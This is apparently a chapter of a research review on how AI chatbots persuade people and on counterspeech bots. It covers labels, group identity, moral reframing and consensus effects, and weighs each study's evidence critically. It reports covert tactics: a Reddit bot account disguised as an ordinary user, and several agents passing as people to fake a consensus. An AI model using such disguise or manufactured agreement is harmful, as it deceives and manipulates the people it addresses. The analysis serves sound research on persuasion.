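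These experiments measured how people felt about a message, so they don't show that people would have been less persuaded by it. The strongest reason to doubt that they would have been is the video experiment on human canvassers, where good listening made people like the canvasser more but didn't make the story more persuasive. Tomaino and Jung's results also suggest that other effects can outweigh any loss of empathy, since participants changed their minds more when they thought they were talking to an AI.

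In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, coldness and weaker persuasion appeared together only when people learned the chatbot's aim, and that knowledge could have caused both. In the medical experiment, the AI label lowered perceived reliability as much as perceived empathy, so if people had followed the advice less, either drop could have been the cause.

Any persuasion lost through lower felt empathy might also be too small to detect. Suppose feeling one SD less understood made people 0.2 SD less persuaded. An AI label that lowered felt empathy by 0.27 SD would reduce persuasion by about 0.05 SD (0.27 × 0.2). Experiments with a few hundred people under each label would usually miss an effect that small. To test the idea properly, researchers would need to vary the chatbot's expressions of empathy and its label separately, then measure both felt empathy and changes of view. Shi and colleagues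 came closest with their personal questions, but asking whether someone has children expresses little empathy.

### What the speaker is asking for

The results fit together better when grouped by what the chatbot wants from the listener.

| Request | Experiment | Human in the comparison | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give up a false belief | Boissin and colleagues | "Expert" | No detectable difference |
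| Give up a false belief | Goel | Human expert or layperson | Only the expert label increased the change |
| Give up a COVID-19 conspiracy theory | Ballot and colleagues | Student, journalist or trainee social worker | Human label more persuasive |
| Change a preference | Tomaino | Another participant | AI label more persuasive |
| Donate | Shi and colleagues | "Jessie" | People who thought the bot was human gave more often |
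| Accept emotional support | Yin and colleagues | A human writer | People felt less heard by an AI |

Burglary figures from a chatbot are as useful to Ana as figures from a neighbour if she trusts them, whether or not the speaker cares about her. If she has had a break-in and wants sympathy, part of what she wants is for someone to care, and learning that a program wrote the message takes some of that away. This would explain why labels affect ratings of emotional support more consistently than they affect factual beliefs.

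No figure can settle a preference the way it can settle a question of fact. Ana likes morning exercise for her own reasons, so it matters more whether the conversation prompts her to think of new ones. Donating, by contrast, means giving something up. Refusing a person can be embarrassing, and refusing a program is much less so, which would give a fundraiser that seems human an advantage that has little to do with the strength of its case.

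This explanation doesn't account for the disagreement between Boissin and Ballot, whose chatbots both argued against conspiracy theories. Ballot and colleagues think that people care more about who is speaking when their health is at stake, and that people may have grown warier of AI between the two experiments. The choice of human label may also explain the disagreement. Some conspiracy believers distrust experts, so calling the partner an "expert" may have lost as much trust as it gained, while a student or a trainee social worker would arouse less suspicion. Testing this would require using both kinds of human label in one experiment, with the same model and conspiracy theories.

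## Experiments that give the chatbot a group identity

A human label indicates that people are talking to a person, but not whether that person belongs to their group. Researchers have brought groups into chatbot conversations in several ways. They call nearly all of these methods "identity", but the methods give people quite different reasons to change their minds.

Suppose a chatbot is trying to persuade Ana to support the hostel. It could use a demographic label by appearing under a picture of a woman of her age and ethnicity. It could draw on shared values by appealing to fairness, which Ana has said matters to her. It could place her in a common group with the hostel's future residents by arguing that they are townspeople like her. Or it could create an apparent consensus by telling her that most of her neighbours support the plan, as could five accounts saying so one after another.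 Only the demographic label describes the chatbot itself. The other approaches can work on Ana while the chatbot remains an outsider, so they are weak tests of whether a persuader needs to belong to the listener's group.

### A face, a gender and a way of arguing

Tanprasert (2025), in *Agent persona design for engagement in virtual dialogic learning environments*, describes a project in which online learners debated AI agents that took the opposite side and varied in social identity and style of argument. 류 (2024), in *Debate Chatbots to Facilitate Critical Thinking on YouTube*, presented the experiment's design and results to a research seminar. The experiment was meant to counter filter bubbles, in which a video site keeps showing people views they already hold.

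Thirty-six Americans watched videos that supported their own views on two topics, tipping and whether it is better to meet online or in person. After each video, they debated a chatbot that argued the opposite view. The chatbot's ethnicity and gender matched the participant's for one topic but not for the other. Its faces came from an image generator.

The chatbot used either a persuasive or a combative style. In the persuasive style, it presented the advantages of its own position while showing understanding for the participant's, so this style included some expressed empathy. In the combative style, it attacked relentlessly and kept pointing out differences of opinion.

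The debates did not significantly change participants' positions, measured on a six-point scale. Some individuals did change their views, including one who favoured tipping but ended up slightly against it after the chatbot argued that relying on tips undermines fair wages. But weak arguments left others surer of their original view, and some participants persuaded the chatbot instead, much as GPT-4o yielded in the experiment by Jiang and colleagues. With 36 people, even comparing each person with themselves would reliably detect only differences of roughly half a standard deviation or more. Many of the effects in larger experiments are smaller than that, so the debates may have had a persuasive effect that this experiment was too small to detect.

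The chatbot's style made more difference than its identity. People who faced the persuasive chatbot put more effort into weighing its arguments, and some said it made good points and gave clear examples. Those who faced the combative one focused on strengthening their own case and finding the source of the disagreement. Ethnicity and gender affected only some aspects of critical thinking, most of all what the researchers called self-regulation, which includes re-examining one's own biases and assumptions. A persuasive out-group chatbot encouraged self-regulation the most.

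This result goes against the idea that people learn best from their own group. But it comes from one of several measures in a very small sample, so it could easily be chance. The matched characteristics also had little to do with the topic, as in many of the canvassing experiments that Broockman and colleagues pooled.

Participants complained that the chatbot repeated itself, missed the context, offered little new and had no real experience. It also seemed to them to be arguing for the sake of arguing, with no view of its own to defend. In Tomaino and Jung's experiments, a similar belief led people to argue less with an AI and change their minds more. Here the belief made the chatbot less useful to people deciding what to think. A demographic label might even draw attention to the missing experience, since people who see a picture of a young waitress may wonder how she managed on tips.

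### What your party thinks

Political parties are more relevant to policy than faces are. The second study in Sheen's (2025) University of Waterloo thesis, *Durable attitude change using active processing*, tested party identity with 867 Americans. The first study had found that the effects of stories lasted longer than those of other kinds of argument.

Participants rated their support for either a legal market in kidneys or free-trade agreements on a scale from 1 to 9. They then exchanged a few messages with GPT-4o and rated the policy again. One version of the chatbot explained why people in the participant's own party support the policy. The other explained why people in the opposing party are against it. Both versions pushed participants towards support, the second by presenting the policy as something their opponents reject. A control group wrote a paragraph about their own view instead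 of chatting.

Sheen expected the out-group version to be more persuasive. Support rose by 0.33 SD after the in-group messages and 0.21 SD after the out-group ones, where SD is the standard deviation of individual changes in support. The difference is in the opposite direction from the prediction and could be chance (*p* = 0.09). A week later, both groups were still more supportive than at the start. But the control group seems to have become more supportive too, and the remaining gap of 0.13 SD between people who had chatted and people who had only written could also be chance.

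The two kinds of message worked about equally well, but this doesn't show that party identity contributed to their effect. In the sample conversations, both versions made much the same case for kidney sales, arguing that a regulated market would shorten waiting lists, save lives and displace the black market, and both added party references. No group heard the arguments without these references, so the study can't separate the effect of the references from that of the arguments.

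In the thesis's first study, a chatbot running on the older GPT-3.5 argued for kidney markets without mentioning parties. Its effect relative to the control group was 0.42 SD, compared with 0.36 SD in the second study. The comparison is rough because the models, participants and topics differed, but nothing suggests that the party references added much.

Besides reporting a disagreement, the out-group messages also included ridicule. One attributed opposition to free trade to "loud politicians who think the world ended in the 1950s." Ridiculing the other party may please some people and make others think less of the chatbot. The in-group messages tied the policy to values such as compassion or personal responsibility, so the comparison is partly between ridicule and shared values.

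In the sample conversations, the chatbot told people what Democrats or Republicans think but never claimed to belong to either party. This is closer to citing an apparent consensus than to sharing an identity with the listener.

Researchers have also varied a chatbot's stated party and its policy position separately. Almost 2,000 Americans talked with a chatbot that claimed to belong to their party or the other one, and that either agreed or disagreed with them. The conversations reduced polarization most when they were surprising, because a chatbot from their own party disagreed or one from the other party agreed, but people's own policy positions hardly changed.

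This is a better test of claimed membership, and it suggests that a group identity can change how people feel about the two sides without changing what they want done. The effect of the identity also depended on what the chatbot said, so the results don't support a general claim that in-group chatbots work or that out-group chatbots do. If Ana expects every resident to oppose the hostel, she learns nothing new from a resident who agrees with her, but one who supports the hostel shows her that her group is less united than she thought.

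### A larger "us"

A chatbot can try to change whom listeners count as part of their group without bringing up its own identity. According to the common in-group identity model, which the psychologists Samuel Gaertner and John Dovidio developed, people treat outsiders better once they see them as part of a larger "us". Jeboda, Dovidio and Kunst (2026) tested this with 658 non-Latino White Americans in *Can Conversational AI loosen Us-Versus-Them Boundaries?*

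Participants had five rounds of conversation with GPT-4o about immigrants from Latin America or, in the active control group, about technology in daily life. A common-identity version stressed a shared place, shared challenges and a shared future, and played down differences. A dual-identity version argued that someone can be fully American and fully Latin American at once. A separate-identity version stressed language barriers and conflicting values. All versions were told to use arguments rather than emotional appeals and to write about 150 words at a time, so they differed in fewer unintended ways than the versions in most experiments on a chatbot's instructions.

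Afterwards, participants rated how much they saw the immigrants as a separate group, how much they saw them as members of both groups, and how willing they were to act on the immigrants' behalf, for instance by signing a petition. The table shows differences from the control group in standard deviations.

| Chatbot's message | Sees a separate group | Sees a dual identity | Willing to act |
|---|---|---|---|
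| Common identity | −0.32 | +0.07 | +0.24 |
| Dual identity | −0.29 | +0.39 | +0.05 |
| Separate identity | −0.04 | +0.10 | +0.04 |

Only the effects of 0.24 SD or more are statistically significant, and the evidence for the one on willingness to act is weak. That effect is significant when the common-identity group is compared with the control group alone, but an overall test of all four groups showed no significant difference. Neither inclusive message significantly changed beliefs about the value of diversity or willingness to give money and goods.

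The researchers also measured behaviour by offering to sign people up for emails from three organizations that help immigrants. On average, people signed up for 0.26 of the three, and the differences between groups could be due to chance. With so few sign-ups, the experiment would have had trouble detecting anything but a large effect.

The messages had the largest effect on how people classify immigrants, so Jeboda and colleagues asked whether the new classification explained the greater willingness to act. People who saw immigrants less as a separate group were more willing to act. In the statistical model, this change in classification accounted for 0.055 points of the common-identity group's 0.40-point lead on a seven-point scale, or about a seventh. Even that share rests on a correlation, and people who already wanted to help immigrants may also be more willing to count them as Americans.

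The common-identity group had the highest average willingness to act against unfair treatment. Earlier researchers had worried that a feeling of unity might make people less willing to act, since it hides that some members of the larger group are worse off.

A more serious problem was that many participants misunderstood the chatbot's message. When asked what it had mainly talked about, 65 percent of the common-identity group chose the wrong answer. Nearly half of those thought it had argued for dual identities, taking "we are all Americans" to mean "they are both". Two people who read the conversations without knowing which group each came from confirmed that the chatbot had almost always followed its instructions.

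Jeboda and colleagues had planned to exclude everyone who failed this check. They relaxed the rule for the common-identity group by accepting either answer, but still excluded 35 percent of that group, compared with 25 percent of the dual-identity group and 2 percent of the control group. The people who remained in the inclusive groups may have been more attentive, or more open to the message, than those in the control group. Participants rated immigrants only after the conversation, so the researchers can't use starting views to correct for this.

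If the excluded 35 percent had been no different from the control group, the effect of common identity on seeing immigrants as a separate group would shrink from 0.32 to about 0.21 SD, and its effect on willingness to act would shrink from 0.24 to about 0.16 SD. The first effect would probably still hold, but the second might not.

The divisive chatbot's failure is more reassuring. It delivered its message in 98 percent of conversations, and only 8 percent of its listeners failed the check, yet they saw no more of a boundary than people who chatted about technology. Costello and colleagues found chatbots about as effective at promoting conspiracy theories as at rebutting them, but that symmetry evidently doesn't hold for every subject. Americans may have heard the arguments for separateness so often that a chatbot had little to add, although the experiment didn't test this.

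For Ana, the equivalent would be a chatbot that talks about the hostel's future residents as people from the same town. This would ask her to change which group she puts them in, whereas an empathy induction would ask her to imagine their feelings. She could accept the change even from a chatbot she regards as a complete outsider.

### Arguments from the listener's own values

Moral matching is a form of moral reframing that starts by measuring the listener's values. Crabtree, Holbein and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Help Reduce Prejudice?*, used it in conversations about transgender rights. They measured how much each of 2,877 Americans cared about five moral concerns (care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity), and shortly afterward assigned each person to a chat with GPT-4o or to no chat.

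The chatbot's instructions were also partly based on deep canvassing. Over about six exchanges, the chatbot was supposed to ask about the person's values, validate them, find common ground, perhaps tell a simulated personal story, and then present transgender rights in terms of those values. For example, it might cite the positions of medical associations to someone who valued authority, or religious teachings on human dignity to someone who valued purity.

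The table shows the effects after the researchers adjusted for people's starting views and for dropouts.

| Outcome | Right after the chat | One week later |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth towards transgender people, 0–100 | +3.9 points | +1.7 points |
| Agreement with transgender rights | +0.09 SD | +0.09 SD |
| Intention to take supportive action | +0.23 SD | +0.04 SD |

The immediate effects were all statistically significant, but none were a week later. Crabtree and colleagues conclude that the gains weakened within a week, which is clearly right for intentions and probably right for warmth. But the estimate for agreement with transgender rights stayed the same. It lost significance because fewer than half of the participants returned, which made it much less precise. The true effect after a week could be zero or twice as large as the immediate one.

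Dropout also makes the immediate results harder to interpret. About 12 percent of people in the chat group left before finishing, compared with 1.5 percent in the group without a chat, and people who dislike the subject may have been the most likely to leave. Under the most pessimistic assumptions about who left, only the effect on intentions stayed above zero. The study had no active control group.

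Whether matching the listener's values helped is more relevant here, but the chatbot matched them poorly. A second AI model coded the conversations, and in about nine in ten the chatbot gave the most weight to fairness, whatever the listener cared about. The chatbot's top two values included both of the listener's top two in 36 percent of conversations and neither in 16 percent.

Crabtree and colleagues used this unevenness to look for an effect of matching. Compared with no overlap, complete overlap in the top two values was associated with about 4.8 more points of warmth immediately afterwards, with no detectable further gain a week later. But the researchers did not assign the degree of matching at random. Since the chatbot nearly always talked about fairness, the well-matched listeners were largely those who valued fairness, and they may be easier to persuade about equal rights anyway.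 The researchers adjusted for people's values, political ideology and starting warmth, which helps but can't remove every such difference.

People who put more weight on purity, loyalty or authority changed their attitudes less. This could be because a mismatch made the chatbot less persuasive, or because conservatives, who tend to stress these values, are harder to persuade about transgender rights whatever anyone says to them.

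Hackenburg and colleagues provide better evidence on this point because they assigned strategies at random. In their study, moral reframing did slightly worse than the basic instruction. Appealing to the listener's values may well help on some subjects, but there is so far little reason to think it explains much of chatbots' persuasive effect.

Shared values can also turn into a claim of shared identity. In one of the conversations, the chatbot began a sentence with "For those of us who believe in compassion and fairness" and went on to suggest contacting lawmakers. The phrase presented the chatbot as one of the people who hold these beliefs, although it has no beliefs. The listener agreed to take action, but had already been agreeing with the chatbot for several turns. To test whether "those of us" matters, a researcher would have to keep the argument and remove only the claim to belong.

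### Several agents that agree

When a chatbot reports what a party or a neighbourhood thinks, the listener has to trust that the consensus exists. Several chatbots in one conversation can display a consensus by agreeing with each other. The classic evidence that such agreement sways people comes from Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, which used human groups. Participants judged the length of lines after hearing the experimenter's accomplices agree on a plainly wrong answer, and they went along with the group about a third of the time. They conformed far less when one accomplice gave the right answer.

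On a forum, one operator could run five accounts that all favour the hostel. Ana might go along with them because she thinks five people are unlikely to make the same mistake, or just because she dislikes being the odd one out. If she learned that all five run on the same model, their agreement would give her little more evidence than a single opinion. She might also stop minding being the odd one out, unless she dislikes disagreeing with programs too. Agreeing agents should therefore have more influence when they pass as people than when they are labelled as AI.

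An agent that begins on the listener's side and is then visibly persuaded would work differently. Ana would lose an ally, and having an ally kept Asch's participants independent. She would also see someone concede without being humiliated, which might make it easier for her to do the same. To separate these effects from that of the number of supporters, an experiment needs a comparison in which the same agent supports the hostel from the start and gives the same reasons.

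Using more agents usually also means presenting more arguments. If five agents each give a participant one reason, those five reasons could be just as persuasive coming from a single agent. This is a real concern because Hackenburg and colleagues' political study found a link between the number of claims and persuasion. A fair test of apparent consensus would include a comparison group in which one agent presents all five reasons.

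Taking part in a group does not by itself make an agent influential. When researchers put language-model agents into group debates with people, the agents blended in and helped the participants get more done, but they were less convincing than the humans.

### Taking the conversation back to people

A changed opinion matters more to a community if the person who holds it raises it with others. The experiments on group identity mostly ask people what they intend to do, without following what they actually do. In the study of transgender rights, the intentions included discussing the subject with friends or family and sharing messages on social media. People who had talked to the chatbot had stronger intentions immediately afterwards, but the difference had almost disappeared a week later. If Ana doesn't meet her neighbours until the following weekend, the chatbot may have little influence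 on what she brings up.

Intentions are a weak guide to behavior, as the gap between attitudes and signatures in the petition experiments showed. In a direct test, people talk to an opinionated chatbot and then to each other, while a comparison group talks to a neutral chatbot first. Such a test needs many participants because people in a group influence one another. Forty people in groups of four provide only ten independent discussions to compare.

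The test would also have to record how people argue, because a chatbot can change that without changing their opinions. Participants who faced the combative YouTube chatbot had practised defending their own case, and might enter the next discussion better prepared but no more willing to listen. Those who faced the persuasive out-group chatbot had begun to question their own assumptions, and might concede a point sooner. People who have just met a reasonable opponent, even a simulated one, may also treat the next real opponent with less hostility and still vote as before.

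## Bots that answer hostile posts on Twitter and Reddit

Researchers who study replies to hostile posts on real platforms can see that someone deleted a comment, but not why. Suppose a man in the online thread about Ana's hostel calls homeless people vermin, then deletes his comment after a stranger replies that some of them are reading the thread. He may have changed his mind about homeless people, or he may only be worried that a neighbour will recognise his username.

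Counterspeech is a public reply to a hateful or hostile post, meant to change how the post's author behaves. It has drawn interest partly because platforms remove so little of this content. An article from the University of Zurich cites leaked documents from 2021 in which Facebook estimated that it could delete no more than 5 percent of hateful comments.

Unlike most participants in laboratory studies, the subjects of field experiments on counterspeech are unpaid and are using the platform as they normally would. In the main experiments, researchers tracked what these users posted afterwards but didn't ask what they believed, so a fall in hostile posts may not mean that anyone's views changed.

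### The same rebuke from four kinds of account

The clearest field test of shared identity took place in 2015, before chatbots could write convincing replies. Munger (2016), in *Tweetment Effects on the Tweeted*, searched Twitter for white men who had directed a slur against Black people at another user. He kept only those who regularly used offensive language, and excluded minors and men who seemed to be joking with friends. Of the remaining 242 men, 51 received no reply and the rest received a message reminding them that "there are real people who are hurt when you harass them".

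Munger called the accounts that sent the message bots, but he ran them by hand. Their cartoon portraits all had the same face and clothes. Some accounts had a portrait with white skin and a name common among white Americans, and others had a portrait with dark skin and a name common among Black Americans. Some had at most ten followers, and others had more than 500, which Munger had bought.

Only the message from white accounts with many followers significantly reduced use of the slur. Compared with men who received no reply, the 50 men in this group used it 0.26 fewer times a day in the first week, 0.16 fewer over two weeks and 0.11 fewer over a month. Munger estimates that together they used it 186 fewer times in that month, or three to four fewer uses per man. After two months he could no longer detect an effect.

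This is better evidence for shared identity than most laboratory tests of a chatbot's identity provide, because the wording never changed and race was directly relevant to the subject. But the white accounts may have persuaded the men because, unlike the Black accounts, they seemed to have no personal stake in objecting to a slur against Black people, rather than because the men saw them as "one of us". Sharing the men's race was not enough by itself, since white accounts with few followers had no significant effect. Munger mainly compared each group with men who received no reply, and with about 50 men in each group, comparisons between the four kinds of account would be imprecise.

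The message also appealed to empathy by asking the men to consider the people they were hurting. It had no detectable effect when it came from three of the four kinds of account. So either the appeal to empathy worked only when it came from the right messenger, or it contributed little and the men responded mainly to disapproval from someone of their own race who seemed important.

Only the 158 anonymous men reduced their use of the slur, although Munger had expected people who used their real name or photograph to care more about a rebuke. Among the other 84, men rebuked by a Black account with few followers used the slur 0.28 more times a day in the following week than men who received no reply. That group probably had fewer than 20 men, so the increase could easily be due to chance. Still, it fits how some men reacted. About 30 percent of those who received the message answered it, some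 with more slurs.

Munger later tried a similar method on people trading political insults during the 2016 presidential campaign. His talk *Experimentally Reducing Partisan Incivility on Twitter* describes accounts that shared each person's political identity and appealed either to care or to authority. He expected care to work best on liberals and authority to work best on conservatives. Munger's *Don't @ Me* reports that messages with a moral appeal reduced incivility more than messages without one, but the results for liberals and conservatives did not match these expectations. Because every account shared the subject's political identity, the experiment can't show whether shared identity made the messages more effective.

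### A polite regular on Reddit

In *Artificial intelligence against hate*, Bilewicz, Tempska and colleagues (2021) used a program that automatically answered personal attacks on two Reddit forums, r/MensRights and r/TooAfraidToAsk. It monitored the forums for about six months and replied to attacks after three to six minutes. It assembled its messages from prewritten parts, so it was closer to a scripted bot than to a modern chatbot.

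The account was also covert. The researchers bought one with a history of posts and gave it a male username, because most users of r/MensRights are men. One researcher also posted from it by hand every day, on subjects such as octopuses and jazz, so that anyone who checked its profile would take it for an ordinary user.

The bot sent each attacker one of three kinds of message. The disapproval message suggested that other users don't accept such language. The abstract-norms message praised respect and the ability to imagine another point of view. The empathy message reminded the attacker that there are "people of flesh and blood" on the other side of the screen. The table shows what share of users' comments were personal attacks in the 60 days before and after.

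| Message | Users | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disapproval | 208 | 2.3% | 1.7% |
| Abstract norms | 141 | 2.1% | 1.4% |
| Empathy induction | 105 | 2.5% | 2.0% |
| None | 437 | 1.9% | 2.0% |

All three messages did better than no message, and the differences between them could be chance. The comparison also doesn't cleanly separate norms from empathy. The disapproval message expressed empathy for the attacker, opening with lines such as "I kind of get how you feel", while the empathy message was about the victim.

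The bigger weakness is the control group, because Bilewicz and colleagues did not assign users to it at random. They took the control users from other forums, so anything that calmed the two monitored forums during those months would look like an effect of the bot. They also picked a random moment for each control user, whereas the bot replied just after someone had attacked another user. People often attack each other during a quarrel, and quarrels end without help from a bot, so some of the drop may be regression to the mean.

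### Speaking up for the target

*Empathy-based counterspeech can reduce racist hate speech* (Hangartner, Gennaro and colleagues, 2021) provided stronger evidence for empathy induction. The researchers randomly assigned 1,350 Twitter users who had posted xenophobic messages to receive either no reply or one that used empathy, humour or a warning about consequences. The empathy replies increased deletions of the original post by 0.2 standard deviations and reduced new xenophobic posts over the next four weeks by 0.1 standard deviations. Humour and warnings had no consistent effect.

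*Empathy Helps Counter Hate Speech*, the Immigration Policy Lab's summary of its study, describes the result as about one-third fewer racist or xenophobic posts, which sounds much larger than 0.1 SD. Both figures can be correct if a few people post a great deal of hate and most post little. The SD is then several times the average, so a third of the average is a small fraction of an SD.

A follow-up experiment, *Counterspeech encouraging users to adopt the perspective of minority groups* (Gennaro, Derksen and colleagues, 2025), tested several ways of inducing empathy and analysed replies to 2,102 xenophobic tweets from late 2021 and early 2022. One version of the message asked the tweet's sender to imagine belonging to the targeted group and reading the tweet. Another said "Think about the last time someone attacked you on Twitter" and compared that experience with the target's. In a third,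 the replying account mentioned a friend or colleague from the group who had received such tweets and found them hurtful. A fourth only expressed disapproval.

In the control group, 5.1 percent of senders deleted their tweet. Among senders who received one of the three empathy messages, 8.7 percent did, or about one extra deletion for every 28 replies. Among those who received a message of disapproval, 6.6 percent did, but the difference from the control group could be chance. The empathy message about the sender's own experience of being attacked did slightly better than the other two, which could also be chance.

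The effect on later posts was less clear. Over the next four weeks, xenophobic tweets made up 0.6 percent of the control group's posts and 0.3 percent in both the empathy and disapproval groups. Neither difference from the control group was statistically significant. Halving the share would matter if it were real, but xenophobic tweets were too rare for the experiment to measure the change precisely.

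People's replies give little sign that the messages changed their minds. Of the senders' 418 replies to the accounts, 13 were apologetic, 180 repeated the hostility or attacked the account, and the rest were neutral. People who deleted their tweets without replying may have been more sympathetic, or they may have just wanted to end an embarrassing exchange.

Tweets that received an empathy message also got fewer likes from other users, an average of 0.91 compared with 1.98 in the control group. Gennaro and colleagues counted deleted tweets as having no likes, but the extra deletions would account for less than a tenth of a like if those tweets were typical. The messages may have discouraged bystanders from showing approval, although the difference was no longer significant after the researchers corrected for testing several outcomes. Senders who get fewer likes have less reason to post such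 tweets again, regardless of what they think of the group they insulted.

The accounts in this experiment had profile pictures of distant figures seen from behind, with no visible race or gender. Inducing empathy can therefore get some people to delete a post even when the account displays no shared identity. Identity could still have played a role, since people may assume that a faceless account belongs to someone like them. The researchers had also bought about 900 followers for each account, which would have given it some of the apparent status that seemed to matter in Munger's experiment.

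### Replies from a language model

Prewritten messages ignore what the person said. *Understanding Counterspeech for Online Harm Mitigation* (2023), a review of the field, warns that there may be no single approach that works in every case. A language model can write a different reply to every post, and in private conversations, chatbots seem to be persuasive partly because they answer people's own reasons.

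*Generative AI may backfire for counterspeech* (Bär, Maarouf and Feuerriegel, 2024) tested replies to 2,664 people who had posted hateful content on Twitter, by then renamed X. The researchers randomly assigned each person no reply, a prewritten reply, or a reply that Meta's model Llama 3 had written for their particular post. Both kinds of reply either asked for empathy with the target or warned about consequences, such as damage to the poster's reputation. The replies came from accounts that had unisex English names and appeared politically neutral. People ran the accounts and checked each message.

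| Reply | Deleted the post | Hateful posts in the next two weeks | Change in average toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.1% | 9.07 | +3.4% |
| Prewritten empathy | 3.9% | 9.20 | +3.0% |
| AI-written empathy | 3.7% | 8.18 | +9.7% |
| Prewritten warning | 7.7% | 8.04 | +1.9% |
| AI-written warning | 5.2% | 9.16 | +4.5% |

Toxicity here is a score from Google's Perspective software, which estimates how rude or disrespectful a text is. After adjusting for people's earlier behaviour, Bär and colleagues found that only the prewritten warning significantly reduced hateful posts, by 1.03 per person. People who received an AI-written empathy message were 2.9 percentage points less likely to delete their post than people who received nothing. The prewritten empathy message lowered the likelihood by 2.6 points, which narrowly missed statistical significance.

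The paper's title names generative AI as the cause, but these deletion figures suggest that the plea for empathy was responsible. People resisted that plea about equally whether a person or a model had written it. The evidence against AI comes from direct comparisons of AI-written and prewritten replies. The AI-written warning led to 0.84 more hateful posts per person than the prewritten one, and the AI-written plea for empathy led to more toxic posts than the prewritten one.

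All of these effects are uncertain. Bär and colleagues made 18 main comparisons, and four were statistically significant, where about one would be expected by chance. None of the four would remain significant after a strict correction for the number of comparisons. In one additional analysis, the difference between the two warnings was no longer significant. The results make a large benefit from AI-written replies unlikely, but they are weak evidence that such replies cause harm.

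The conflict with Hangartner's experiment is harder to explain. Empathy worked in that experiment and warnings did not, while in this one the only benefit came from a warning. Bär and colleagues suggest that Twitter became more hostile between the experiments and that people faced fewer repercussions for what they posted. That might make people less willing to listen to a plea for empathy, but it doesn't explain why a warning about repercussions would start to work. People in the 2024 control group were also no less willing to delete posts than those in Gennaro's, although the two samples differ in other ways.

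Bär and colleagues also suggest that people recognised the AI-written text and resented it, particularly when it was meant to convey empathy. This would fit experiments in which people felt less heard once they thought a machine had written a supportive message. But Bär and colleagues didn't ask anyone whether they had noticed that the text was AI-written, and the prewritten empathy message lowered deletions almost as much as the AI-written one.

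Replies that state a simple opinion may do better in a hostile thread. *Collective moderation of hate, toxicity, and extremity in online discussions* examined more than 130,000 discussions on German Twitter over four years from 2015. Replies that stated a simple opinion without insults were followed by the least hate, even when they offered no facts. In private political conversations, by contrast, checkable claims seem to account for much of the persuasion. But the Twitter study was observational, and people may be more willing to state a calm opinion in a thread that is already calming down.

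### Two meanings of "tailored"

*Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech* (Cima, Miaschi and colleagues, July 2026) seems to contradict Bär's result. In this study, versions of the model Llama 2 replied to 128 toxic comments from political forums on Reddit. Some versions received only the comment, while others also received up to two earlier messages from the thread, the commenter's previous comments, or both.

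Nearly 4,800 crowdworkers rated a selection of the replies. They rated replies from the version given both the thread and ten of the author's earlier comments as significantly more suitable than the basic version's, and significantly more likely to persuade the author to be civil. When the raters could also see the context, only replies from the version given just the thread were rated significantly more likely than the basic version's to persuade the author.

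The two studies use "generic" to mean different things. Bär and colleagues call a reply generic if it is a prewritten message that could go under any hateful post, and contextualized if a model writes it in response to a particular post. Cima and colleagues call that second kind generic, and their contextualized replies add information about the conversation or the author. So Bär's experiment tests whether a reply written for the post does better than a stock message, and Cima's tests whether extra context improves a reply written for the post. Stock warnings could therefore work better than AI-written ones even if AI-written ones improve when the model is given the thread.

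The studies also looked at different people's reactions. Bär and colleagues tracked the people who had posted hate. Cima and colleagues asked onlookers to guess how a reply would affect someone else, and they stress that they measured perceived persuasiveness. An onlooker may admire a patient reply that addresses everything the poster said, even though the poster may find it patronising or be alarmed that a stranger has read his old comments.

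Extra tailoring didn't always help, even with onlookers. Cima and colleagues trained some versions further on counterspeech or ordinary Reddit conversations. Raters thought these versions sounded more human but were less relevant and less persuasive. One version, which had learned to write like a Reddit user, had the same information about the thread and the author as the best version, but about nine in ten of its replies made no appeal to behave better, and almost 9 percent were toxic.

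That finding also weakens the idea that AI replies fail mainly because they sound artificial, at least for onlookers. The raters may also have preferred some replies partly because they were long enough to contain an argument. Replies from the versions with additional training averaged between 12 and 19 tokens (words or parts of words), compared with 56 for the basic version and 74 for the one that saw both the thread and the author's comments.

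To settle the matter, researchers would have to randomly assign real users to receive a stock message, a reply based on the post alone, or a reply based on the whole thread. They would also have to ask those users whether they thought a machine had written the reply. Otherwise, researchers couldn't tell whether a message failed because it was bad or because people rejected its source.

### Private chats after a removed comment

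A single public reply gives a chatbot little chance to use the abilities it shows in laboratory conversations. Foote and colleagues gave a chatbot more opportunity by having it talk with people privately. Working with the moderators of seven large Reddit forums, they invited people whose comments moderators had removed and software had rated as toxic. They told these people that they would be talking to a chatbot, and paid no one to take part.

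About 12 percent agreed, giving 893 participants. The researchers randomly assigned some of them to a control group that received no chat, because people willing to discuss their behaviour might have improved anyway. A chatbot running on GPT-3.5 or, later, GPT-4 messaged the others.

The early chatbots asked people why they had written the removed comment. One version then told stories about the harm such comments do, another appealed to the forum's rules, and a third had no particular strategy. Many people found the chatbots condescending, particularly when they told stories or cited norms. People may have felt lectured because a chatbot can't claim to have been hurt by such comments or to have lived by the forum's rules, as a human member could.

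Foote and colleagues therefore made their chatbots more casual partway through and had them open with a broad question, such as what makes an online conversation productive or whether the person had done something online that they weren't proud of. The share of conversations with some self-reflection rose from 12 to 34 percent, and the share with hostility fell from 29 to 11 percent.

The gentler manner probably helped, but the researchers changed the invitation at the same time. The early invitation mentioned the removed comment, and 20 percent of people accepted it. The later one asked about their behaviour in general, and 9 percent accepted. People who were still angry about losing a comment may have been more likely to accept the early invitation, which would have made those conversations more hostile regardless of what the chatbot said.

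Some participants answered candidly. One said that loneliness made rejection by strangers hard to bear and that they let out pent-up anger in their replies. Another thanked the chatbot and promised to be less toxic. Others said they enjoyed venting and saw no reason to stop.

None of this produced a measurable change in behaviour. Over the four weeks after the removed comment, people who had heard from a chatbot were about as toxic as the control group, and moderators were about as likely to remove another of their comments. They also posted about as much as before. No version of the chatbot did significantly better than the control group, and people who had reflected on their behaviour improved no more than those who hadn't.

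Foote and colleagues didn't survey people's attitudes, so the chatbots may have changed some minds without changing how people posted. The participants' promises aren't good evidence of changed minds, since people may have made them only to be polite. Many also told the chatbot they already knew their comments were wrong, so it had no belief to correct. Their difficulty was keeping their temper in the next argument, when the chatbot would not be there.

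The conversations were also short, typically three messages from each side, and some people never answered the opening question. The people who talked most thoughtfully may have had little to improve, since most Reddit users who post toxic comments do so only occasionally. Users who had been more toxic before the experiment were more likely to be hostile to the chatbot.

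## The covert experiment on r/changemyview

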